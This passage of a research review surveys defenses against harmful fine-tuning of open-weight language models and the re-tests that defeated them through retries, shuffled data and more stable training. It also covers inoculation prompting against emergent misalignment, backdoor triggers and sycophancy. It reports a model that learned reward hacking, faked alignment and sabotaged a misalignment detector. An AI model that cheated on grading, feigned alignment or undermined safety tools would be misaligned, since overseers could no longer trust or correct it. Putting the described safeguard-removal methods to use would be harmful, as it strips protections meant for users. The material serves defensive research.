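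$$G_{t+1} \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t+1)} G_0 \;-\; c \sum_{i=0}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-i)} \|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where

$$c = \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

The printed sum starts at i = 1, but the derivation requires i = 0, the gradient at the released weights. With κ = 1,000, the first term keeps at least 74% of the gap after 100 steps. The second term subtracts an amount that grows with the squared gradients. In the one-step example, the gradient is so large that the limit drops below zero and guarantees nothing. Harmful training is therefore certain to be slow only if the condition number is high and the gradients stay small, as they do on a plateau.

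The defender creates the plateau around weights that produce refusals, and the ordinary safety training loss keeps the model there. A plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has nearly learned the harmful task.

The BECON method adds two kinds of term to safety training. The plateau term is almost the same as Booster's penalty on the benefit of a simulated harmful step, but gives more weight to the examples that the step affects most. The other terms raise the condition number. Calculating this number exactly is impractical for a large language model, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. It then pushes the smallest squared gradient down and the largest up, as substitutes for the smallest and largest singular values.

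These two aims partly conflict, because the plateau term favors small harmful gradients while one of the condition-number terms increases the largest one. To check the substitute for curvature, the researchers measured the actual curvature in one small part of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The condition number rose during training, but this is weak evidence about larger models.

In the main experiments, a customer fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The table shows the harmful scores after fine-tuning on three tasks.

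| Safety training | Film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| BECON, plateau term only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| BECON, complete | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

(Another table in the paper gives 10.4 for the plateau term alone on mathematics.) The mathematics results support the theory, since neither part alone works nearly as well as the combination. On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms alone did as well, or nearly as well, as the complete method. The results also vary between models. Combining the terms helped Gemma-2-9B on news topics, lowering its score from 14.2 to 4.2, but Qwen3-4B did better on mathematics with the condition-number terms alone (3.1 against 4.8). Plateaus often help, but these experiments don't show that they are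 always necessary.

BECON worked well against one attack that used harmful examples from a different dataset. These examples made up 10% of the customer's data, and BECON's harmful scores stayed between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary safety training. BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%.

### How long the delay lasts

The second set of experiments used only harmful data, as an attacker with open weights might. The table shows harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after different numbers of passes through the data.

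| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

All four defenses delayed the attack, but none stopped it. Booster, which does not address the condition number, did slightly better than BECON from the tenth pass onward. The evidence that RepNoise resists the attack longest comes from a single run, in which it scored 15.7 after 20 passes. In two further runs it scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's scores stayed between 24.6 and 27.5.

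Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. At five times the rate used in the table, five passes raised BECON's score from 1.0 to 34.3. Rosati and colleagues had warned that flattening the loss alone was unlikely to work because it would allow larger stable steps. In principle, BECON's condition-number terms address this by increasing the steepest curvature, which should limit the learning rate. Training still worked at the higher rate, so the limit was not low enough to prevent the attack. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

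### What the guarantees assume about the optimizer

An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Each theory covers only some of the procedures an attacker could use.

| Defense | What the theory offers | What it assumes about the attacker's training |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | A reason to expect harmful training to be harder, but no number of steps | An approximate model of how training moves through the weights |
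| Condition-number immunization | A slowly shrinking upper limit on the error | Gradient descent on a final classifier only, with fixed linear features and a squared-error loss |
| SpecDef | A number of steps, sufficient to guarantee a given result, that rises with curvature | A gradient-based optimizer at its best learning rate, a smooth loss, and no deliberate attempt to undo the defense |
| BECON | A lower limit on the remaining loss | Plain gradient descent on all the harmful data at once, a limited learning rate and a bowl-shaped loss |

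Fine-tuning a language model rarely meets these assumptions. The loss is not bowl-shaped, and people usually train on small random batches with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW in their attacks and left extending their theory to random batches for future work. The evidence for BECON therefore comes from its experiments, and the theorem mainly gives a reason to try it.

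SpecDef has the broadest support of the four. Its developers extended the analysis to optimizers that estimate curvature, and the three such optimizers they tested also failed to train the model when the multipliers were high enough. But they also proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo SpecDef.

### A host in which the pathogen grows poorly

Nothing in these methods resembles a learned immune response. RepNoise trains on unweakened harmful answers, but uses them to find information to erase. Condition-number immunization uses the harmful task's inputs but not its answers. As with Booster, nothing in the defended model acts against harmful data during an attack.

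A closer comparison is a host in which the pathogen grows poorly. The malaria parasite, for example, grows less well in the red blood cells of people who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene. They inherit this protection, so it doesn't depend on earlier exposure, and they can still catch malaria. Similarly, harmful training still takes hold in the defended models, but later.

Such a defense may also slow harmless training. Zheng and colleagues' analysis implies that if the data for the harmful and harmless tasks vary most and least in the same directions, no feature extractor can give the harmful task the worst possible conditioning while giving the harmless task the best.

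## What changes when the attacker controls the training

People who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene still have an immune system that responds when they catch malaria. A language model that resists harmful training has only the defenses its developer built into its weights beforehand. This difference supports a four-premise argument that the vaccine comparison fails for open weights, whichever defense the developer uses.

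1. A vaccinated body acts during an infection. Its memory cells multiply and produce antibodies, and nobody has to start or supervise the process.
2. A model has no process of its own during fine-tuning. Its weights are numbers in a file, which change only when someone's software changes them.
3. With open weights, the attacker runs this software. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rule and the number of steps, and can retry in private with a fresh copy of the weights.
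4. The defender can't intervene after release.

If all four are true, any protection must lie entirely in the starting weights, and it must hold against whichever procedure the attacker chooses.

The second premise is mostly right. The starting weights influence training because they determine the gradients, and Booster and the condition-number methods rely on this. But the developer has to set that influence in advance. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model writes its own answers, and a model that always refused would give the grader nothing harmful to reward. An attacker can get around this with supervised fine-tuning, where the harmful answers come from the dataset.

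Retrying makes the third premise more serious than it may seem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A defense that stops 80% of attempts would fail against about 67% of attackers who try five times and 99% of those who try 20 times. Someone who recovers from a disease is usually better protected the next time, but an attacker can start each attempt with a fresh copy of the weights that is exactly as vulnerable as the last one.

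### Diseases that damage the immune system

Measles and HIV are hard cases for the first premise because both attack the system that is supposed to respond. The measles virus infects memory cells left by earlier infections and vaccinations, and can destroy enough of them that people lose their immunity to other diseases. HIV infects helper T cells, which coordinate much of the immune response, and without treatment it gradually depletes them. Harmful fine-tuning similarly alters the weights that contain the safeguard.

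The measles virus can destroy immune memory cells, but the vaccine still works because a vaccinated person's antibodies usually stop the virus before it destroys many of them. An open-weight model has no such early response, since an attacker's first training step changes its weights.

HIV is the closer parallel, but a newly infected body still produces antibodies and killer T cells that partly control the virus for years. HIV escapes them through random mutation and selection, whereas an attacker can read about a defense and plan around it. The first premise therefore needs a small correction, since some infections do disable the body's defenses, though they have to overcome an active response to do it. HIV, the nearest medical counterpart to an attack on open weights, also still has no licensed vaccine, although this is in large part because it mutates rapidly and can lie dormant in cells.

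### Three settings with different amounts of control

The third and fourth premises are true only of weights that the attacker holds.

| | Fine-tuning service run by the developer | Released or stolen weights | The developer's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | The customer, who may be an attacker | The attacker | The developer, who may not know its flaws |
| Who runs the training | The developer | The attacker | The developer |
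| Who can monitor and stop it | The developer | Only the attacker | The developer |
| What the developer can do if safety fails | Withhold or withdraw the model | Nothing about existing copies | Return to an earlier version |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do afterward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because it cannot reliably stop people from using copies they already have. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with open weights.

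Someone who steals a model's weights has the same control over its training. The model may be less resistant to harmful retraining, because a developer who never meant to release it may have relied on monitoring and filters to keep it safe.

When developers train a model on their own flawed data, a protective method only has to work with the training procedure they use. The argument from attacker control doesn't apply, because nobody is searching for a procedure that defeats the safeguard.

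### Tamper-resistant training

The best-known attempt to put lasting protection into open weights is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), developed by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 training steps. In terms of the immunization conditions, TAR aims for weak resistance.

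TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its internal values for text about biological weapons. Training then repeats three steps.

1. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, using an attack drawn at random from a prepared set.
2. It measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, which is low if the copy still performs badly on the harmful task.
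3. It calculates the gradient of this loss at the attacked weights but applies it to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves general abilities.

The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\left(\text{attack}(\theta)\right)\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λ values balance resistance against usefulness. An exact gradient would have to account for how every one of the 64 steps depends on the starting weights. TAR avoids this by treating the change made by the attack as fixed.

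Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with a tamper-resistance loss that rewards the attacked copy for being maximally uncertain about the next token than with the more obvious choice of making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. When they maximized the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. The loss that rewards uncertainty eventually held back the simulated attack for its entire length.

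The TAR experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over up to 26 attacks. It includes LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a model, for comparison.

| Subject | No defense | LLMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge: no defense → TAR |
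|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR was far more resistant than earlier methods, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points. A version that protected refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those used in its training.

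### What happened when others repeated the attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) re-tested TAR and representation noising. It used the models that the defenses' developers had released and only the kinds of attack that those developers had considered.

Some of the new attacks differed from the originals only in random factors. The original test of representation noising used the training examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each. All three raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions from about 25% to above 60% at least once. The original figures fell within the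 range of these repeats, so they were genuine results, but an attacker can keep the best of several runs, as the retry formula describes.

Making small changes to the training procedure, or switching to widely used training software, made the attacks on TAR succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's resistance to very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. More stable training largely removed this obstacle.

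They also objected to averaging results across attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined listed 28 "adversaries" for biosecurity, but 20 of these were the same type of attack on the same data with different settings. If nine attacks left accuracy at 25% and a tenth raised it to 70%, the average would be 29.5%, which looks like a successful defense, but an attacker would use the tenth. Averages make more sense in vaccine trials, because a virus doesn't choose the most successful of many attempts. For open-weight models, the average mainly describes people who remove a safeguard by accident.

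Another group of tests asked whether the defenses had removed harmful knowledge at all. The model protected by representation noising became much more willing to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples. TAR's model largely regained its hazardous biology knowledge from training on data it was supposed to remember. An earlier TAR model didn't even need training: when the researchers wrapped the questions in a standard chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. None of these changes could have supplied the missing knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. (A later TAR model fixed the problem with the chat format but became too quick to refuse harmless biology questions.)

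Removing the knowledge successfully might not be enough either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the amount of harmful information in a released model can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In a simplified version of the argument, a model has one weight w and answers wx to an input x, which is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is x. If the developer sets w to 0, the model always answers 0, and its output contains no information about the correct answer. The gradient of the loss ½(wx − x)² is then −1, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to 1, and every answer is correct.

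Rosati and colleagues also point out that two models can give identical outputs but learn at different speeds because their weights are arranged differently. One model had been trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out. Rearranging its weights in this way let it match an unfiltered model's accuracy on the attack's training questions (69.3% against 68.9%), but it still scored lower on new questions (54.0% against 60.0%).

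### Later tests on more models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models, five of them with added defenses, under nine kinds of attack. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 sets of training options and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. For every model, the worst attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

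TAR lowered the worst score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to new models, using the settings each defense's developers recommended. With Booster, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine seriously damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them with an average harmfulness of at least 0.70. These results are much worse than those in the defenses' original papers, which mostly tested weaker attacks.

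According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by outsiders have found resistance to several hundred training steps at best. Each step uses a batch of examples, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. At 32 examples per batch, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples, but several hundred steps is still a short training run.

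### Whether a partial defense is worth having

A defense that an expert can break may still stop people with less money or skill. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they tested may raise costs for some attackers. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this when they tuned two of the defenses against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every harmfulness score was at least 0.82.

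The extra cost may be too small to matter. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although it is unclear how hard suitable data is to find. Rosati and colleagues proved in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that, for a broad class of defenses that slow training, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by increasing the model's size linearly. Some attackers won't need to train at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can manipulate its prompts or internal values more cheaply.

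The case for raising attackers' costs is weaker still because modified models can be shared. Once one capable attacker has removed a model's refusals and published the result, anyone can download it for free, and thousands of such models are already available. Raising costs can therefore deter someone with a small budget who wants an unusual harmful ability that no published model has, but it does little to preserve ordinary refusals once a popular model is public.

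The case for partial defenses is much stronger on a fine-tuning service, because the provider can add other protections. It can mix safety examples into the customer's data, limit how far training moves the weights, or repair the model afterwards. Akram and colleagues describe the weaknesses of such measures. Filters miss disguised examples, privacy rules or contracts may prevent a full inspection of the data, and a provider that finds a damaged model may not know which examples caused the damage. The provider can still withhold a model that fails a safety test, although a test can miss harmful behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger. A defense such as Booster can therefore be useful even if it stops only some attacks, because the provider can respond after training has started, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

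It is also fair not to demand perfection, since vaccines aren't perfect either. Qi and colleagues make a similar point with burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers can decide whether that is enough. A model's developer could likewise state which attacks a defense withstands and for how long. But a safe's owner may have an alarm that brings help within those 15 minutes, whereas nobody intervenes when someone attacks a downloaded model. If the possible harm is a biological weapon, one successful attacker may be enough, so a defense that only delays the attack gives little reassurance.

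Partial protection is easier to justify against accidents, because someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose isn't looking for the settings that most damage its safeguards. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 for a version protected by a defense called CRL. Under malicious attacks, both versions averaged 0.85.

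## Inoculation prompting: the method and its results

Developers who fine-tune a model on their own flawed data also control the training prompts. In inoculation prompting, they leave the flawed responses unchanged and add to the prompts an instruction to produce the flaw.

Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025. Tan and colleagues did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. Daniel Tan suggested the name to them when they discovered the overlap, so for that group at least, the comparison with vaccines came after the method.

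### One training example, before and after

The simplest of Tan and colleagues' datasets pairs school math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. In one example, the user asks in English how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, and the target response works out the answer, 72, in that format. A developer might want the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish.

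The inoculated version of this example keeps the same question and response and adds only a system prompt: "You always speak in Spanish." The developer adds this sentence to every example, fine-tunes the model as usual, and then tests it without the sentence.

If x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with the added instruction and y the target response, the training loss changes from the first of these sums to the second:

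$$\sum_{i} -\log p\left(y_i \mid x_i\right) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i} -\log p\left(y_i \mid x'_i\right)$$

People who use the model afterward give it x, the prompt without the instruction. Each gradient step in training still makes capitalized Spanish more probable, but after a prompt that asks for Spanish. The method works if the model, given x, writes in capitals but not in Spanish.

Researchers implement the method differently. Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, while Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message because the model lost less of its ability that way in early trials. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) randomly picks one of three wordings of the instruction for each example. It also computes the loss on every token, including the instruction, whereas the OpenAI service that Tan and colleagues used computes it only on the assistant's response.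 Using every token suppressed other traits in the same data more strongly, which a developer may or may not want.

A developer also has to decide which examples get the instruction. If only some of them show the unwanted trait, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends adding the instruction only to those. The other, clean examples get different prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and explicit negations of the inoculation prompt. To do this, the developer has to know which examples are clean.

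### Capitals without Spanish

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the capitalized Spanish answers and then gave it 100 general prompts unrelated to mathematics. Without inoculation, the model answered in capitalized Spanish. When the training data included the instruction about Spanish, it almost never used Spanish but often still wrote in capitals. When the instruction was "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish without the capitals. The separation was imperfect because inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, which the researchers could not explain.

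They repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the share of answers that showed only one of the two traits, under two system prompts absent from the inoculated training data.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals, "helpful assistant" prompt | Spanish without capitals, same prompt | English in capitals, with "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, with "Be concise" added |
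|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Write in capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculating against Spanish gave the intended result in 75% of answers when the test prompt included a two-word request for concision, but in only 35% when it didn't. The table doesn't break down the remaining answers given without the request, which could have both traits or neither.

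In another experiment, the two traits never appeared together, as half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered about 60% of new prompts in Spanish and 40% in French. When Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and left the French half alone, the model reliably answered in French. Reversing the arrangement made it reliably answer in Spanish.

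### One prompt against three kinds of bad data

These language experiments are easy to score, but speaking Spanish is harmless. The more important test concerned emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it in GPT-4.1. One was the insecure code from the original study, and another contained reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task.

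They created the third dataset themselves, and it contains nothing harmful. Users ask about taste in art, music or buildings, and the assistant expresses unusual preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. Fine-tuning on these answers still made GPT-4.1 give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while fine-tuning on popular preferences did not.

A single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment from all three datasets. The researchers describe the remaining rate as very low but not zero. They saw similar reductions in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B, though these models had been less misaligned to begin with.

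The tests used the eight hand-picked questions that Schreiber and Goldstein criticized. Their criticism matters less here than it did for estimating how common misalignment is, because a method that brings the misalignment rate close to zero on these questions has passed a fairly demanding test, although the questions cover few subjects.

The inoculated models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset. Without any special prompt, they wrote insecure code, exploited the grading of harmless tasks and preferred unpopular art. Tan and colleagues suggest that these habits remained because the prompt described general malice and none of the habits in particular. The models therefore learned the habits without the malice that usually results from them. A developer who also wants secure code would need more than this prompt.

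The prompt's wording made a surprising difference. Both prompts containing the word "malicious" brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" worked much less well. Dubiński and colleagues got a weaker result with a prompt that didn't mention malice. Their training data led models to claim to be Hitler, and their prompt told the models to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In ordinary use, inoculation largely stopped the models from claiming to be Hitler but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%.

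### Placebo prompts, hidden triggers and owls

Adding any sentence to the training prompts makes them differ from the test prompts, and that difference alone might reduce how much of the trained behavior carries over. Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing two similar prompts on the insecure-code data. The inoculation prompt described a model that writes code for users and has the special trait that its code often contains a subtle error. The placebo replaced the trait with a statement that users often ask for code. Both ended by describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless outside of code. Only the prompt that mentioned the errors prevented emergent misalignment, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

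A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model so that it misbehaves when a secret trigger appears and seems normal otherwise. The backdoor experiment used a more complicated dataset, which combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with an odd marker string in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. A model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present. The researchers then tried five inoculation prompts, paraphrased here.

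| Inoculation prompt | Did it disable the trigger? |
|---|---|
| Malicious and evil, but only when this exact marker appears | Largely |
| Malicious and evil, but only when an unusual token appears | Largely |
| Has an unusual behavior, but only when an unusual token appears | Largely |
| Malicious and evil | Much less |
| Is learning an unusual behavior through fine-tuning | Much less |

A defender can therefore protect a model without knowing the marker or which examples the attacker has poisoned. A prompt that named the marker would be less useful, because anyone who knew the marker could search the data for it. The defender still has to guess that the data contains a backdoor and that an unusual token triggers it. The general prompt about malice worked well on the other three datasets but was a poor defense against the backdoor.

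The protection can be even narrower. In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, a fresh GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, compared with 10% before. Adding "You really love owls" to the training prompts prevented the increase, as did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The researchers concluded that the word "owl" mattered here, not the meaning of the sentence. They present these results as preliminary.

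A prompt can also work without naming the trait if the model has learned to associate the prompt with that trait. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When this second round used a neutral system prompt, the model began answering in German even when told "You are Bob". When it used "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. If the researchers skipped the first round, the Alice prompt gave no such protection. In a similar experiment where Alice stood for capital letters, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect than a plain instruction to write in capitals.

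### Four flawed datasets and a simpler alternative

Wichers and colleagues focused instead on whether the model still learns the useful part of its flawed training data. They compared inoculation prompting with a simpler method called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), which leaves the training data unchanged and adds a safety instruction when people use the model. They tested four kinds of data, usually with at least five training runs each.

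| Model | Flawed training data | Unwanted trait | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base | Python solutions that return the value the visible test expects | Cheating on tests | All four prompts beat PTST; with two, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a high rating | Rating by that shortcut | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy; the worst still clearly beat PTST |
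| Gemma 2B Instruct | Mathematics questions in which the user's proposed answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts that presented the user as correct reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Reddit replies that are both persuasive and toxic | Harassment | Four of five prompts lowered the harassment score below PTST's; persuasiveness rose slightly |

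The first result is the most striking because every solution in the training data was a cheat. One of the inoculation prompts asked for code that passes the visible test and fails on anything else. When the researchers left out the prompt at test time, the model wrote more programs that also passed two hidden tests than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned from the examples to follow instructions and write proper code without learning to cheat. But it was a base model with no earlier training in following instructions, so it had a lot of room to improve. Mixtral Instruct, which already had such training, improved only slightly when trained on the same data.

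In the restaurant experiment, the researchers reversed the pattern for the test, so that reviews mentioning ambiance had low ratings and a model relying on the shortcut would do badly. Prompts that described the real pattern helped much more than prompts that described a false pattern about food or shoe size. This agrees with the placebo result, as does the finding that irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" generally failed on the other datasets.

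The sycophancy experiment shows how easily a developer can choose the wrong words. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The researchers also tried asking the model to praise the user, since the training responses were full of compliments. The model then praised users less often but still agreed with their mistakes, even though praise and agreement look like parts of one trait to a human reader.

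### Choosing a prompt before training

Fine-tuning a model once for every candidate prompt would take a lot of compute. Wichers and colleagues instead propose giving each candidate to the model before training and measuring how strongly it elicits the unwanted trait. The candidate that elicits the trait most strongly should be the best inoculation prompt.

They tested this by correlating the two quantities across their prompts. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating on tests with Mixtral (0.60 in one of the paper's figure captions), 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. Squaring these values shows that a straight line accounts for about a third of the variation in the two weakest cases and four-fifths in the strongest.

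These figures probably overstate how well the rule works. The researchers included neutral and irrelevant prompts, which mostly neither elicit the trait nor protect against it, and these easy cases raise the correlation. The rule may be less useful to a developer choosing among serious candidates. In the sycophancy experiment, three prompts elicited plenty of sycophancy but protected poorly against it. The rule was better at ruling prompts out, because every prompt in that experiment that failed to elicit extra sycophancy also failed as an inoculation.

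Eliciting cheating before training is a useful sign that a prompt will work as an inoculation, but it isn't a strict requirement. The rule failed completely for the Qwen-2 base model. None of the inoculation prompts elicited any cheating before training, probably because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, yet the same prompts protected the model when used in training. The model may have begun to follow the instruction as it learned to follow instructions in general, though the experiment doesn't test that. With Mixtral, an example of a cheating solution placed in the prompt also elicited no cheating but still worked well as an inoculation.

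### Side effects

Real datasets often contain few bad examples, so a developer may add an inoculation prompt to a lot of data that doesn't need it. Wichers and colleagues applied their prompts to clean versions of all four datasets and found no significant loss of the desired skill. However, the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general, while the one trained on clean code did not.

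Another worry is that a model trained to misbehave on request will do so more readily. Inoculation had this effect in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B base, cheated more when told to and also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, although these results come from single runs. Qwen-2 base and Mixtral became slightly less willing to help with harmful requests. The model trained on toxic Reddit replies wrote milder answers than its uninoculated counterpart, even when told to be mean.

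Tan and colleagues found slightly more harmful answers from their inoculated insecure-code models, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest inoculating before safety training, so that it can correct any extra willingness to give harmful answers. Wichers and colleagues suggest mixing examples of refusals into the training data.

The suppressed trait also remains available to some degree. A prompt such as "You are evil" brought the misalignment back in Tan and colleagues' models, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise concludes that the method lowers a behavior's default rate without making it inaccessible. Tan and colleagues' original title used the word "suppress", but the conference version, as cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), has the more modest wording "can reduce trait expression".

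### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat without any examples of cheating in its data. If a grader rewards programs for passing tests, the model may learn that tampering with the tests earns the same reward.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting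 misalignment. RLHF corrected its behavior in chat but not in programming tasks.

The researchers then varied the system prompt's instructions about cheating. Prompts that strictly forbade it led to far more misalignment, while prompts that allowed or encouraged it dramatically reduced misalignment. Forbidding cheating more firmly, which is a developer's natural reaction, presumably made things worse because the grader kept rewarding the model for cheating.

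The aim was narrower than in Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, where inoculation was supposed to reduce the cheating itself. Telling a model that it may cheat keeps the cheating from leading to lying and sabotage, but does not discourage the model from cheating during training. A later experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that learned to hack their rewards under an inoculation prompt were about as well aligned as models that never learned to hack.

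*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a follow-up note by one of the method's developers, credits the Anthropic study with showing that inoculation can prevent misalignment from naturally occurring reward hacking. The hacking was not entirely natural, because the model had received hints. But the model found and practiced the cheats during training, which is much closer to how developers encounter the problem than training on a dataset made entirely of cheating solutions.

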